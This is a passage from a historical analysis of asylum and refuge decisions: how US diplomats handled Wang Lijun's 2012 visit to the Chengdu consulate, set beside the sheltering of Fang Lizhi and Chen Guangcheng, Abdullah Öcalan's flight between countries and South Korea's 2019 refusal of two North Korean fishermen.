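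He had asked for the meeting as vice mayor, and he began by talking about environmental protection, education and science. Then he told the diplomats that his criminal investigations had put him in danger, and he asked for shelter. About 30 Americans worked at the consulate, mainly on visas and trade. The consul general was out of town, and his subordinates alerted the embassy in Beijing, which alerted Washington. Wang then gave the diplomats a rambling account of power and corruption in Chongqing and said that Gu had been involved in Heywood's death.

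The police soon learned where Wang was. According to the BBC's *Hillary Clinton*, Clinton told an audience at Chatham House, a London think-tank, in October 2013 that officers loyal to Bo had quickly surrounded the consulate and that the situation was becoming very dangerous. The Washington Free Beacon's *Clinton Turned Away High-Level Chinese Defector to Assist Beijing Leaders*, published during her 2016 presidential campaign, reports that local Chengdu officers later replaced the armed police from Chongqing. But according to a congressional commission's report, which the Washington Free Beacon had quoted in 2012, many Chongqing police were still in a stand-off outside when Wang left. The difference matters because the Americans' main defence is that they kept him out of the hands of Bo's men.

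Sichuan's security officials reported Wang's arrival to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and the ministry told President Hu Jintao and other leaders. They sent staff to Chengdu on the afternoon of 7 February. Meanwhile, the Americans let Wang telephone officials in Beijing who he hoped would help him, and Clinton says the Americans also contacted the central government. That night an official from a Beijing ministry escorted Wang past the police. The Ministry of State Security took him to Beijing the next day.

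The main accounts conflict on several points:

| | Xinhua | US officials in Myers and Landler | Officials in the Washington Free Beacon's *Defection Denied* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he ask for asylum? | Yes, he filled out an application | He sought it, but diplomats pre-empted a formal application | Yes, and Washington refused |
| Did he hand over documents? | No mention | No, he brought some but kept them | He gave information; no mention of papers |
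| Who decided in Washington? | No mention | The State Department | The vice president's office, against State and Justice officials |
| Why did he leave? | Chinese envoys persuaded him | He arranged for a Beijing official to escort him | Washington turned him away |

### The asylum form

The speaker in the leaked briefing said Wang had filed his asylum application "according to U.S. regulations". American officials told Myers and Landler that the diplomats had headed off any such application because they doubted he was eligible and saw no easy way to get him out of China. Publicly, State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland said Wang had come to a scheduled meeting and left "of his own volition", and that the department did not discuss asylum, according to the Guardian's *Chinese police chief suspected of trying to defect visited consulate, US confirms*.

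Each government had a reason for its account. Chinese prosecutors were charging Wang with defection, and a completed asylum form helped prove the charge. The Americans would have found his departure harder to defend if they had rejected a formal request. But nobody can apply for US asylum at a consulate, so no form Wang filled out in Chengdu could have opened an asylum case.

Wang probably asked for asylum, perhaps in writing, and the diplomats declined to treat it as an application. Some officials suggested to Reuters that he had at least hinted at a wish for asylum, in a report carried by Al Arabiya as *Did U.S. fumble chance to peer inside China’s secretive leadership?*. Clinton's remark in 2013 that he "did not fit any of the categories" for asylum also implies that the Americans had considered it.

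On this reading, the two sides disagree mainly about paperwork. The Chengdu diplomats told Washington immediately, unlike the Border Patrol agents in Medvid's case, so it mattered much less whether Wang used the right words or form.

### The papers he kept

According to the American officials, Wang's documents contained accusations against Bo and Gu. One official called the documents technical descriptions of police investigations. The Washington Free Beacon reported in 2016 that Wang also claimed to have internal party and government documents, and said he would arrange to release them if the Chongqing police caught him. It also reported that he had brought a suitcase containing several hundred thousand dollars in cash. None of these accounts describes him giving the diplomats any papers.

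Wang faced a version of the "vicious circle" that Tolkachev had complained about. His papers were the best proof of his story, but giving them to the Americans would have weakened his bargaining position and strengthened Beijing's case that he had betrayed state secrets. Because he kept them, Washington had to judge him on what he said, and officials who read reports of his account found it dense, arcane and confusing.

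### Who decided

People briefed on the case told Myers and Landler that the State Department had made the decision after informing senior White House officials. In the Wall Street Journal report *U.S. Saw Top Cop as Risky Asylum Candidate*, Solomon and Barrett (2012) likewise found that National Security Council staff knew about Wang while he was in the consulate. Administration officials told them that nobody briefed President Obama until Wang had left.

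The Washington Free Beacon's sources gave a different account in the spring of 2012. They said the consulate and the State Department exchanged at least three cables, and officials from several agencies argued over the case by teleconference. By their account, Michael Posner, the State Department's senior human rights official, wanted to help Wang leave China and put his case before a federal judge in California. Antony Blinken, Vice President Biden's national security adviser, opposed this and won. He supposedly feared that China would cancel a visit by Xi Jinping, then vice president and the likely next leader, whom Biden was about to host.

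This account is detailed, and the positions fit the jobs of the people who supposedly took them. But all of its sources on the argument are anonymous, and in 2016 the same outlet, the Washington Free Beacon, reported only that Biden's aides had wanted the State Department to settle the matter quickly. It could not establish whether they had pressed Clinton to give Wang up, and it now blamed her. The New York Times's sources were anonymous too, and some may have wanted to keep the White House out of an embarrassing story in an election year.

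Blinken had no authority of his own over the State Department, though he could certainly have won an argument. Most likely, the department made the decision itself, knowing that the White House did not want Wang to spoil Xi's visit.

### Handover or chosen exit

Both governments said that Wang left voluntarily. At Chatham House, Clinton said he "kept saying that he wanted to get the truth to Beijing", and that the Americans had offered to arrange it. In her memoir, *Hard Choices* (2014), she wrote that the Americans asked Wang what he wanted, then contacted the central authorities and suggested that he would surrender if Beijing would listen to his testimony.

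Other accounts make Wang's departure sound less voluntary. The Japan Times wrote that the consulate had "turned away" an asylum seeker. Officials told Reuters that the consulate's staff "arranged for, or persuaded" him to leave. Some of Solomon and Barrett's sources spoke of turning him over to the central authorities for his own safety.

Clinton had direct knowledge of the case, but she was defending her own department, and she did not say when Wang learned that he could not go to the United States. If he already knew, he may have wanted to get the truth to Beijing because he saw it as the better of two Chinese captors. The Washington Free Beacon reports that the refusal came before the bargaining with Beijing. Even without a formal refusal, the standard warning to walk-ins would have told him not to count on reaching the United States.

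According to the Chinese accounts, the Chongqing government sent its own people into the consulate before Beijing's staff arrived, to persuade Wang to leave. The American accounts omit this. Wang had fled to the consulate to escape Bo, who ran Chongqing. If this is true, the Americans let people who answered to Bo press Wang there, much as they had let Soviet officials sit in on Medvid's interviews.

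Wang did not leave with the Chongqing delegation, however. He stayed until someone came from Beijing. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had advised President Clinton, said Wang trusted this person, which suggests that Wang preferred the central government to Bo. He could choose who took him into custody, but he probably could not avoid custody.

### Could the Americans have kept him?

American officials gave several reasons for not sheltering Wang any longer, the strongest being that they could not get him out of China. Jeffrey Bader, who had advised Obama on China, said there were hundreds of Chinese security officers outside the consulate. Wang would have needed Beijing's consent or a secret escape to reach an airport.

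Some current and former intelligence officials thought the CIA could have moved Wang to another hiding place and then out of the country, or helped him slip away with a promise of asylum at any US post in the region that he could reach. Both options depended on secrecy, but the Ministry of State Security knew where he was almost from the start. John Tkacik, a former State Department specialist on China who criticised the handling of the case, agreed that escape became impossible once Chinese security knew.

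This was a good reason not to promise Wang a new life in the United States, but it did not settle how long he could stay in the consulate. The dissident Fang Lizhi had spent about a year in the US embassy in Beijing before China let him leave. Clinton wrote that the Americans could not keep Wang "in the consulate forever". They could, however, have kept him for several weeks while they questioned him and bargained with Beijing.

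A longer stay could also have endangered Wang. On 7 February Beijing wanted him out of Bo's reach and sent someone to collect him. If the Americans had kept him, China's leaders might have come to see him mainly as a traitor in foreign hands, and Bo would have had more time to rally support. Wang's safety depended on the split between Beijing and Chongqing, and the Americans could not know how long it would last.

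### A policeman, not a dissident

Clinton said that Wang had a record of "corruption, of thuggishness, brutality". A senior official told Solomon and Barrett that he had been a governor's enforcer, not a freedom fighter. US law denies asylum to people who have helped to persecute others, and a police chief with Wang's reputation might well have fallen under that rule, but nobody held a hearing on what he had done.

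Wang's past mattered less for temporary refuge, which depends mainly on how much danger a person is in. A bad record did not always rule out accepting a defector either. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who had directed intelligence policy in Reagan's White House, pointed out that the United States had accepted communist intelligence officers with ugly records, including Ion Pacepa, the Romanian intelligence chief who defected in 1978. If Washington had thought Wang's knowledge as valuable as Pacepa's, it might have been more willing to overlook his record.

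Officials also doubted whether Wang met the legal definition of a refugee, which depends on why a person is in danger as well as on the danger itself. His defenders overstated their case; the Washington Free Beacon treated his statement that he feared for his safety as enough. Wang could have argued that the danger was political because Bo was punishing him for exposing corruption. But he had held power under Bo for years and had helped to hide the murder he was now reporting. Jim Tom Haynes, an immigration lawyer in Washington, thought his attempt "far-fetched".

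The State Department's walk-in guidance includes police officers and party officials in a list of people who might turn up at an embassy, not of people who qualify for asylum. The outlet was therefore also wrong in 2016 when it cited the list as evidence that the guidance contradicted Clinton.

The guidance shows that parole was a possible alternative to asylum. Wang arguably met every ground for parole that Solomon and Barrett list from it, as a politically sensitive figure of special interest who was in immediate danger. But parole would not have got him past the police outside.

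He also seems to have qualified for temporary refuge. Clinton wrote that giving him to the men outside would "effectively have been a death sentence". The consulate sheltered him for 33 hours, whether or not it called this temporary refuge. The guidance also says that refuge should end as soon as circumstances permit, and the Americans could argue that they did once Beijing's official arrived. That argument works only if Wang was safe with Beijing, and Clinton's account gives little evidence that he was. The only condition she mentions is that Beijing should listen to his testimony, and she mentions no promise about how it would treat him.

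### The visit

Xi was due to meet Biden in Washington on 14 February, a week after Wang left the consulate. Myers and Landler judged that granting Wang asylum could have soured the trip or led to its cancellation. Clinton did not cite the visit as a reason in her public remarks, but an official would have had little to gain by admitting that it influenced the decision.

China's vice foreign minister, Cui Tiankai, said on 9 February that the affair would not affect Xi's visit, according to VOA's *China Downplays Rumors Surrounding Top Politician* (2012). Caixin's *Controversy Surrounds Chongqing Official* (2012) quoted him as saying that the matter had been "resolved quite smoothly". Wang was already in Chinese custody by then, so these calm remarks do not show how China would have reacted if the Americans had kept him.

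An approaching summit did not always decide such cases. Less than three months later, the State Department sheltered the blind activist Chen Guangcheng days before Clinton was due in Beijing for talks. Xi's visit therefore cannot fully explain why the Americans refused to keep Wang. It may better explain their hurry, since a long stay would have coincided with Xi's arrival.

### What was he worth?

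American officials told Reuters that the government had considered Wang of marginal intelligence value. They saw the affair as mostly a minor local dispute between people of doubtful character, and concluded that it did not seriously threaten the party's hold on China. His account was not a high priority for US intelligence collection. Some officials in Washington who would normally have heard about his most sensational claim, the murder, did not learn of it until the press reported his visit.

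The judgement may have been honest, but it was a poor forecast. Bo lost his post in Chongqing in March and his Politburo seat in April, in what became China's biggest political scandal in a generation. Clinton admitted in her memoir that "we had no idea how explosive his story would prove". Lieberthal, who defended the decision, told Myers and Landler that Wang had obviously been "a very big deal" from the moment he walked in. If the case was marginal, it is also odd that the administration kept the cables even from senior officials who would normally have seen them, though it may have been protecting relations with China as much as the information.

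The officials had a better argument than they usually get credit for. Wang's story about Bo was much more useful to Bo's rivals in Beijing than to the United States, which could not arrest anybody in Chongqing. The Americans also heard the main accusation without having to keep him. They told the British government about it early on, and William Hague, the British foreign secretary, later confirmed to Parliament that Wang had made it.

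But Wang knew more than the details of one murder. As police chief he had presumably learned how Chinese security services watched people, and how senior officials in Chongqing made money and fought one another. DeGraffenreid thought he would have been "pure gold", because the United States had so few sources inside the Chinese government. The Washington Free Beacon reports that the CIA got some valuable information from him about operating in China. But Wang was tired and frightened, and he spent part of his 33 hours in the consulate on the telephone trying to save his life, so he could not have told the Americans everything he knew.

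None of the officials quoted in these reports suspected that Beijing had sent Wang as a provocation. They doubted his character and some of his stories, but they could check at least part of what he said, since the British could look into Heywood's death. Questioning Wang further also carried none of the risk that had made the CIA wary of meeting Tolkachev.

### The quarrel in Congress

Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, wrote to Clinton within days to demand every cable, email and memo on the case by 17 February. At that day's press briefing, which ENEWSPF (2012) published, Nuland said only that the department was working on the request. More than two months later the committee still had none of the documents, and officials briefed its members in private on 26 April.

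Ros-Lehtinen said that the administration might have turned away both an asylum seeker and a valuable intelligence source. Another critic, Michael Pillsbury, who had advised Republican presidents on China, feared that the case would discourage people who had evidence of corruption or a well-founded fear of persecution. Haynes, by contrast, thought that diplomats would not want to encourage large numbers of people to seek refuge in embassies.

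The administration replied that it had protected Wang from Bo's police and made sure he could take his accusations to Beijing. "He was not tossed out," a senior official told Myers and Landler. Lieberthal asked what the United States would have gained by getting involved in what he called "a Chinese on Chinese affair". The Americans stayed quiet about the case afterwards, and Clinton wrote that the Chinese were grateful for their discretion.

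This reply is right that if the consulate had put Wang out on the first evening, Bo's officers would almost certainly have seized him, and his evidence might have disappeared with him. But the Americans cannot take all the credit for getting his story to Beijing. China's leaders knew within hours that he was in the consulate and had their own reasons to find out why. The consulate's main contribution was to keep him safe until officials from Beijing arrived.

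The critics were most persuasive when they argued for keeping Wang longer rather than granting him asylum. Peter Navarro, then an adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, argued that Wang should at least have received temporary refuge while officials questioned him. Tkacik thought the diplomats had not pressed Wang for more because they believed they could never get him out of China. If so, they were wrong to hold back, because his information was valuable whether or not he could leave. Tkacik also argued that Xi's visit had achieved so little that a few more weeks of questioning would have been worth the trouble. He was judging with four years of hindsight, and he assumed that Wang would have kept talking after realising that the Americans would not save him.

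### Fifteen years

A court in Chengdu tried Wang in September 2012, holding the first session in secret (Wong, *Trial Begins for Police Chief in Chinese Scandal*, 2012). On 24 September it sentenced him to 15 years in prison for defection, abuse of power, taking bribes and "bending the law for selfish ends", the last for covering up Heywood's murder. Human rights activists complained that the only account of the trial was the one the court released through Xinhua (Radio Free Asia, *Wang Gets 15 Years*, 2012).

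Wang's sentence was lighter than it might have been. Myers and Landler had written in April that he could face execution if convicted of treason, and the court gave him credit for his disclosures about Bo. To that extent, he was right to gamble on Beijing, and the Americans were right that he would be safer there than with Bo's police. But he went to prison partly for seeking American protection. Hu Shuli, the editor of the Chinese magazine Caixin, wrote that he had had no choice but to enter the consulate.

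Gu received a suspended death sentence, which Chinese courts usually commute to life imprisonment. In 2013 Bo was convicted of bribery, corruption and abuse of power and sentenced to life in prison. According to the South China Morning Post's *US consulate in Chengdu at centre of two key moments*, many observers thought his fall helped prompt the anti-corruption campaign that Xi used to become China's most powerful leader since Mao.

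## Two dissidents the US embassy in Beijing did shelter: Fang Lizhi and Chen Guangcheng

American officials defended Wang's departure partly by saying that they could not have got him out of China. They had no way of getting Fang Lizhi out in 1989 or Chen Guangcheng out in 2012 either, but diplomats went into the city to fetch both men and sheltered them in the Beijing embassy. Both were dissidents whom many Americans already admired, and neither had secrets to offer.

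### The embassy talks Fang out of staying

The Communist Party expelled Fang, an astrophysicist, in 1987 after he encouraged student demonstrations. In January 1989 he wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's real leader, asking for amnesty for political prisoners. The next month President George H.W. Bush invited Fang to a barbecue at a Beijing hotel, but Chinese police stopped Fang from getting there. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, blamed the US ambassador for inviting Fang without consulting Washington. According to ChinaFile's *Events Were Regrettable*, the White House and State Department had both cleared the guest list.

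On the night of 3 June the Chinese army shot its way into central Beijing to clear the protesters from Tiananmen Square. Two days later Fang, his wife Li Shuxian and their son went to the US embassy with Perry Link, an American scholar who ran the Beijing office of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Link describes the visit in Liu He's *Perry Link on Getting to Know June 4 Intellectuals* (2024).

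Two diplomats, Raymond Burghardt and McKinney Russell, talked with the family for about three hours. They said that Fang could not apply for asylum at the embassy but could ask for temporary refuge, for which Link thought he probably qualified. Fang asked whether they could keep his stay secret, because he did not want to help the party portray the protests as an American plot. They said no, because the room was probably bugged and Chinese employees had seen him come in. They could not say when he would get out, and mentioned people in Europe who had waited 15 years. They also suggested a visa, and Fang filled in the form, although his main difficulty was reaching the airport. By the end of the afternoon he had decided to leave, and Link took the family to a hotel.

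The participants disagree on whether this was a refusal. In Link's account, Fang weighed his options and chose to leave. James Lilley, the ambassador, who was not in the room, said in an oral history that the embassy "convinced him to leave" and that its regulations required such warnings (Lilley (2016), in *Ambassador James R. Lilley*). The embassy's acting political counsellor told Washington that it had turned the family away. All three accounts could describe the same conversation, since three hours of honest warnings can have much the same effect as a refusal.

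### Washington sends them back to the hotel

Jeffrey Bader, then acting head of the State Department's China desk and later one of Obama's advisers, took the counsellor's call. In Brookings' *June 4, 1989*, he recalls telling the embassy, in unprintable language, to reverse the decision and bring the family back, and says the president supported him. Link, drawing on a journalist's later book, writes that Bush himself got angry and said "Go get them." Both accounts may be true, since Bader could have given the order before Bush confirmed it.

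Late that night Burghardt knocked on Fang's hotel door and invited the family to stay at the embassy for as long as they needed, as guests of President Bush. Diplomats smuggled them in by van.

According to ChinaFile, the reversal came because officials in Washington realized the administration would look awful if something terrible happened to Fang and people learned that the embassy had turned him away. This is plausible because Bush had already embarrassed himself over Fang once. That June, the Los Angeles Times comment *Fang Lizhi, the ‘Contaminant’* said that sheltering Fang helped make up for the "earlier show of timidity" at the barbecue.

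But concern about appearances does not explain everything American officials did that summer. Bader says they helped numerous other dissidents escape abroad or to Hong Kong with less publicity, which would have earned Bush little credit. Lilley remembered that one other dissident tried to get into the embassy, but his staff talked the person out of it. He mentions no order from Washington to find that person. Officials seem to have been willing to help little-known dissidents, but Fang probably got a room in the embassy because he was famous.

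### Deng's price

Burghardt and his colleague agreed on the way back to keep Fang's return secret, but the White House spokesman announced it within two days. Lilley noted that the Australians also had someone in their embassy, which never leaked. On 11 June the Chinese authorities issued a warrant for Fang and Li. They accused the embassy of harbouring the "criminal who created this violence", according to an embassy cable summarised in USC US-China Institute's *Tiananmen Square Document 26*. The embassy later got a hint that China might send in an armed police team to arrest Fang, and Washington warned that this would end relations between the two countries.

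The couple spent nearly 13 months in a windowless room, and only five or six Americans knew where it was. Fang wrote cosmology papers on an old Apple computer that a departing diplomat had given him.

In the autumn of 1989 Deng offered terms through two old acquaintances, former president Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger. Fang's memoir, China Perspective's *我经历的1989-1990中美互动(B)* (2011), reprints the talking points that American diplomats used in reply. Deng had asked for three things:

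- a written statement from Fang about his activities;
- an agreement that he would stay out of politics;
- his family's departure from China, preferably to the United States.

The second was awkward because the US government could not legally guarantee what anyone living in America would say. The diplomats offered to act as a "mailman" between Fang and Beijing, and to report that he would do only research "for a period of time" after leaving. Fang was pleased with this phrase because nobody had specified whether the period was a day or ten years.

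Fang also wrote the statement, which ChinaFile published in English as *The Past and the Future*. It is hard to read as a confession, since he called Marxism obsolete, said that 40 years of party rule had been a disappointment, and took "conscientious note" that the government considered such views counter-revolutionary.

When Scowcroft flew to Beijing on 9 December, the embassy expected him to fly the couple out on his plane, and they packed. The Chinese then added two demands. They wanted the United States to lift the economic sanctions it had imposed after the killings and to invite the party's new leader, Jiang Zemin, to visit. Scowcroft answered that Americans would never accept lifting sanctions in exchange for Fang, and in Fang's account the talks broke down. In January the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed reports of an agreement as "speculation pure and simple" (Los Angeles Times'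 *No Release for Dissident, Beijing Says*).

Lilley's account suggests something close to this trade happened anyway. He says that on the same December visit Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, gave the Chinese a "road map". The United States would gradually stop opposing World Bank loans to China, then worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year, and support a Japanese loan package of $5.6 billion. China would free several hundred prisoners, lift martial law and let Fang go. The steps would be spaced out so that the Chinese could appear to be acting on their own initiative. The plan nearly failed in February 1990, when a US Treasury official who had not heard of it told a World Bank meeting that there would be no more loans.

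The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since Scowcroft could refuse an explicit exchange while Eagleburger proposed an implicit one. Lilley was also better placed to know what happened after December, because by then Fang was mostly waiting.

Fang and Li flew to Britain on 25 June 1990. The Chinese and US governments each described the departure in terms that suited them. The Chinese state news agency said China had let them leave for medical reasons after "signs of repentance", according to Deseret News' *China allows 2 dissidents to end yearlong refuge*. The White House welcomed the departure as a "farsighted, significant step" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater*, 1990). Time's *China Saving Face All Around* reported that Fang had acknowledged violating China's constitution and vaguely promised not to act against the country. It linked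 the timing to a summit of the leading industrial countries, whose partial ban on loans Beijing wanted lifted. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had attached no special conditions to Fang's stay (Hansard, 1990).

### Chen's call

Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer, had defended women whom officials had forced to have abortions or sterilisations. He served 51 months in prison on charges of damaging property and blocking traffic, and then local security forces confined him to his house for 19 months without charging him. They beat him and his wife after he made a video about the confinement. He escaped on 22 April 2012.

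On the morning of 26 April, a caller told the embassy that Chen had reached Beijing, about 350 miles from his village, with a broken foot, and asked the Americans to come and get him. *Head of State* (Glasser, 2012) describes how the request reached Clinton. The embassy's human rights officers took it to the deputy head of mission, who passed it to Washington. There it went from the Asia desk to Kurt Campbell, the assistant secretary for East Asia, and then to Jake Sullivan, one of Clinton's closest aides. Late that evening, Washington time, Sullivan gathered the department's senior officials, briefed the White House, and telephoned Clinton at home. She approved the rescue in the second of two long conversations.

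Clinton's officials spent the rest of the night worrying that China might cancel the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual US–China talks she was due to attend in Beijing the following week, or at least her meetings with the president and the premier. Clinton later explained the decision to Dai Bingguo, the state councillor who handled the case for China, by saying that "we have to follow our values". That argument would have applied equally to a less famous victim, but Clinton had already named Chen in a speech the previous November. The Washington Post's *A pivotal moment for U.S. role in Chinese human rights* (2012), an editorial published the day after his call, said that he clearly qualified for asylum, though activists in touch with him said he wanted to stay in China.

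### A deal that lasted one evening

American negotiators had less than five days before Clinton arrived, and nobody wanted another 13-month stay like Fang's. They got an agreement that matched what Chen wanted at the time. He would live outside his village and study law at a Chinese university, and Beijing promised he would be safe. On 2 May they drove him to a Beijing hospital, where he met his wife and children. The negotiators announced their success just before Clinton sat down to dinner with Dai.

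Chen had changed his mind before the dinner was over. His supporters spread his doubts on Twitter, and he told the Associated Press that he wanted to go to America. The Americans had left nobody with him at the hospital. An embassy official rang him every 20 minutes from 10 pm but never got through, although several newspapers did.

The Chinese had already made one agreement and refused to discuss another. On Thursday Chen telephoned a congressional hearing from his hospital bed and said he feared for his safety. On Friday morning, a few hours before the Dialogue ended, Clinton met Dai privately and described the political uproar over the case in the United States. An adviser who was present thought the mention of the hearing finally got the Chinese side's attention. Dai let the negotiations continue, and by the end of the day the two governments had agreed that Chen could study in the United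 States. He left on 19 May with his wife and children and settled in New York.

Chen's first agreement was much like what the Americans had done for Wang. Local officials were the immediate threat to both men, and the Americans entrusted both to the central government. When Chen regretted the agreement, he had a telephone, foreign reporters and a congressional committee to help him, none of which Wang had once he was in custody.

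### Beside Wang

| | Wang, February 2012 | Fang, June 1989 | Chen, April 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral standing | Feared police chief who had fallen out with his patron | China's best-known dissident | Lawyer for victims of forced abortion and sterilisation |
| Public attention | Famous in China, little known in America | Widely known since Bush's barbecue | Known to Congress, the press and Clinton |
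| Record in office | Years running police forces | Former university vice-president | None |
| Intelligence value | Probably high, though officials rated it marginal | None apparent | None apparent |
| Way out of China | Only with Beijing's consent | Only with Beijing's consent | Only with Beijing's consent |
| Timing | A week before Xi Jinping's US visit | The day after the killings | A week before the Dialogue |
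| Who decided | State Department, after informing the White House | Embassy discouraged him; Bader and Bush overruled it | Clinton, with the White House informed |

Two of the reasons for not keeping Wang look weaker beside the cases of Fang and Chen. One is that he had no way out of China. Burghardt gave Fang the same warning, but Washington still took Fang in and spent a year negotiating. The Americans could try to obtain an exit afterwards if they wanted to. The police cordon in Chengdu gave them more reason to doubt they could get Wang out, but Chinese troops were also on the street outside the embassy on the day Fang first came.

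The diplomatic calendar did not stop Clinton from sheltering Chen days before a meeting she had worked hard to create and was about to attend, but it still mattered. The deadline probably contributed to the hasty first agreement and to the absence of US officials at Chen's hospital bedside. It may also have made refusing him riskier, because Clinton was about to arrive with a planeload of reporters who would have asked about him.

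If anything, the US gave longer shelter to the men with less intelligence value. Wang, who knew the most about how the Chinese state worked, stayed for 33 hours, while Fang and Chen, who apparently knew no secrets, stayed until China made an offer. The rank of the officials who decided does not explain the difference between Wang and Chen either, since the State Department decided both cases and told the White House. Rank mattered more for Fang, who got his first answer from diplomats following the usual rules and his second from people who could set those rules aside.

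The remaining explanations are moral standing, public attention and record in office, and two cases cannot show which of them mattered. Fang and Chen were both admired and famous, and neither had ever commanded police. Separating these influences would require a case involving a famous official with an ugly record or a blameless dissident whom nobody knew. The person Lilley's staff talked out of the embassy might be an example of the second, but Lilley gives no name or reasons. Officials cited the difference in record. Nine days before Chen's call, Myers and Landler quoted Bader, who had ordered Fang's return, as saying that Fang was "a special case" and no precedent for a former provincial police commissioner.

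Chen's case was also connected to Wang's. Clinton approved the rescue on the evening before her officials had to brief the House Committee on Foreign Affairs about Wang. No participant has said that this influenced her. But the administration was already under attack for turning Wang away, which gave it an extra reason not to turn Chen away. Chen might have got a more hesitant answer in January, before Wang's case.

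### What the shelter cost

The embassy struggled to do its ordinary work while Fang was there. Chinese contacts stopped visiting, and armed soldiers surrounded the compound until he left. Nixon complained about them when he visited in the autumn of 1989. They disappeared the next day but returned a week after Nixon left.

The concessions on loans were larger, but they restored what the United States had withheld because of the killings, and it got the release of prisoners and an end to martial law as well as Fang's freedom. Sheltering Fang had given Beijing something to bargain with, and he compared its conduct to the old kidnappers' rule of no ransom, no release.

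It is hard to measure how much Fang damaged US-China relations because they were already collapsing. *Time* called him the main obstacle to improving them. But on 7 June 1989 the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in its cable *China* (1989), was already expecting strain from the suspension of arms sales as well as from dissidents' requests for asylum. It thought the Chinese foreign minister had probably cancelled a trip to Washington because of the arms decision. The two governments also continued business they both valued. In April 1990, with Fang still in the embassy, the Chinese flew Lilley to watch one of their rockets launch an American-built satellite, although they seated him at the second-ranking table.

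Fang's release also helped Bush at home. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's Release of Fang Eases Pressure on Bush* predicted that it would help the president defend his decision to renew China's normal trading status. The Senate's Republican leader called it "tangible evidence" that Bush's policy was working.

Chen's stay did much less diplomatic damage. One American official said they had pushed the Chinese system "just about to the breaking point", but the Dialogue went ahead, and Clinton and Dai discussed Iran, North Korea and Syria while their aides argued about Chen elsewhere. Dai told her, "We never want to talk about this man again with anybody," according to the South China Morning Post's *Hillary Clinton sheds light on Wang Lijun and Chen Guangcheng asylum requests*.

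The affair harmed Chen's relatives more than either government. Within days of his escape, activists reported that the authorities had arrested his brother and nephew. His wife and children left with him, but the agreement Glasser describes didn't cover anyone else in the family.

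## People refused as dangerous: Abdullah Öcalan in 1998–99 and two North Korean fishermen in 2019

Sheltering Fang and Chen caused the United States diplomatic trouble, but nobody thought either man would hurt anyone. South Korea refused two North Korean fishermen in 2019 partly because it said they were dangerous, and danger was also a concern in every decision about Abdullah Öcalan in 1998–99.

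Öcalan was the fugitive leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed movement that had fought the Turkish state since 1984. He was not a defector and had no government secrets to offer. His case is still relevant to refusal because he sought shelter in one country after another within four months while Turkey, the state he was fleeing, put pressure on his hosts. They all knew who he was, so doubts about whether he was genuine played no part.

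### Syria gives way

Öcalan had lived in Syria since 1979. Syria had old quarrels with Turkey over the province of Hatay and the water of the Tigris and Euphrates, and sheltering the PKK gave it some leverage. In the autumn of 1998 Turkey moved troops to the border and openly threatened force. Syria expelled Öcalan on 9 October. Eleven days later it signed an agreement with Turkey at Adana, in southern Turkey, promising to stop supporting the PKK.

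Öcalan was no more dangerous to Syrians in October 1998 than he had been for the previous 19 years. But keeping him now risked war with Turkey, a much stronger neighbour, and Syria no longer had the Soviet backing it had once relied on. Turkey's success in forcing him out also showed other governments how far it would go to get him.

### Greece and Russia pass him on

Öcalan reached Greece the same day. The Greek authorities refused his application for asylum and told him to leave within two hours, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Öcalan v. Turkey*. The next day he flew to Moscow on a plane chartered by the Greek secret services. Sending him to Russia meant that Greece neither kept him nor handed him to Turkey. Keeping him was risky because Greece had come close to fighting Turkey over an uninhabited islet in 1996, but handing him over would have caused outrage because many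 Greeks sympathised with the Kurds.

In Russia the Duma, the lower house of parliament, accepted Öcalan's asylum application, but the prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, did not carry out the decision. Unlike the deputies, he would have had to deal with Turkey afterwards. His main concerns were probably gas sales and Chechnya. Russia had agreed in 1997 to sell Turkey gas through a new pipeline under the Black Sea. It had also recently fought separatists in Chechnya, and Turkey might help them if Russia sheltered Turkey's rebels.

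### Germany leaves him with Italy

On 12 November Öcalan flew to Rome, where the Italian police detained him. Turkey demanded his extradition, but Italian law forbade extradition to a country where he could face the death penalty. Germany had no death penalty and had a warrant for his arrest in connection with killings by the PKK. Italy could have sent him there for trial if Germany had asked.

Germany had a warrant for Öcalan's arrest but did not request his extradition. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government preferred to leave him free abroad because it feared that a trial would set off violence between Turks and Kurds in Germany, where some two million Turkish citizens lived. The fear was reasonable. In February 1999, after Turkey had caught Öcalan, PKK supporters who believed Israel had helped tried to storm the Israeli consulate in Berlin, and the guards shot three of them dead.

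Italy now held Öcalan but could not send him to Turkey, and Germany did not want him. In December a court in Rome lifted the restrictions on his movements. Meanwhile, Turks were boycotting Italian goods. The Italian government made clear that it wanted him to leave, and he left in mid-January 1999.

According to Statewatch's *European rights court condemns Turkey in Ocalan case*, he then returned to Russia, went back to Greece and finally went to Kenya. His prospects were worse this time, because governments had seen how Turkey treated Syria and Italy and could not expect another country to take him from them. Russia made him leave. Sympathisers then flew him secretly into Greece, whose government looked for another country to take him. The Netherlands would not let his plane land. The Greeks finally put him in their ambassador's residence in Nairobi. According to a case summary published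 by Lexploria, a Kenyan official separated him from the ambassador on 15 February and took him to an aircraft where Turkish officials were waiting to arrest him.

No European government had returned Öcalan to Turkey, so each could say it had obeyed the rule against sending people into danger. But between them they had moved him from Italy, where the law protected him from a possible death sentence, to Kenya, where Turkey could seize him. His record made this easier to defend. Turkish courts had issued seven warrants accusing him of founding an armed gang and instigating deadly terrorist acts, and Article 1F might well have excluded him from refugee status. However, a government that really considered him a terrorist had a reason to want him on trial, and Germany, which had the best opportunity to try him, chose not to.

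### Five days in November 2019

On 2 November 2019, after a two-day pursuit, the South Korean navy caught a North Korean squid boat with two men aboard, aged 22 and 23. Asia Media International's *NORTH KOREA* (2019) reports that they confessed to killing their captain, with a third man, because he treated them harshly, and then killing the rest of the crew to cover it up. In all, 16 people died. The three men then returned to a North Korean port, where police caught one, and the other two fled south. During their interrogation, the two asked in writing to stay in South Korea.

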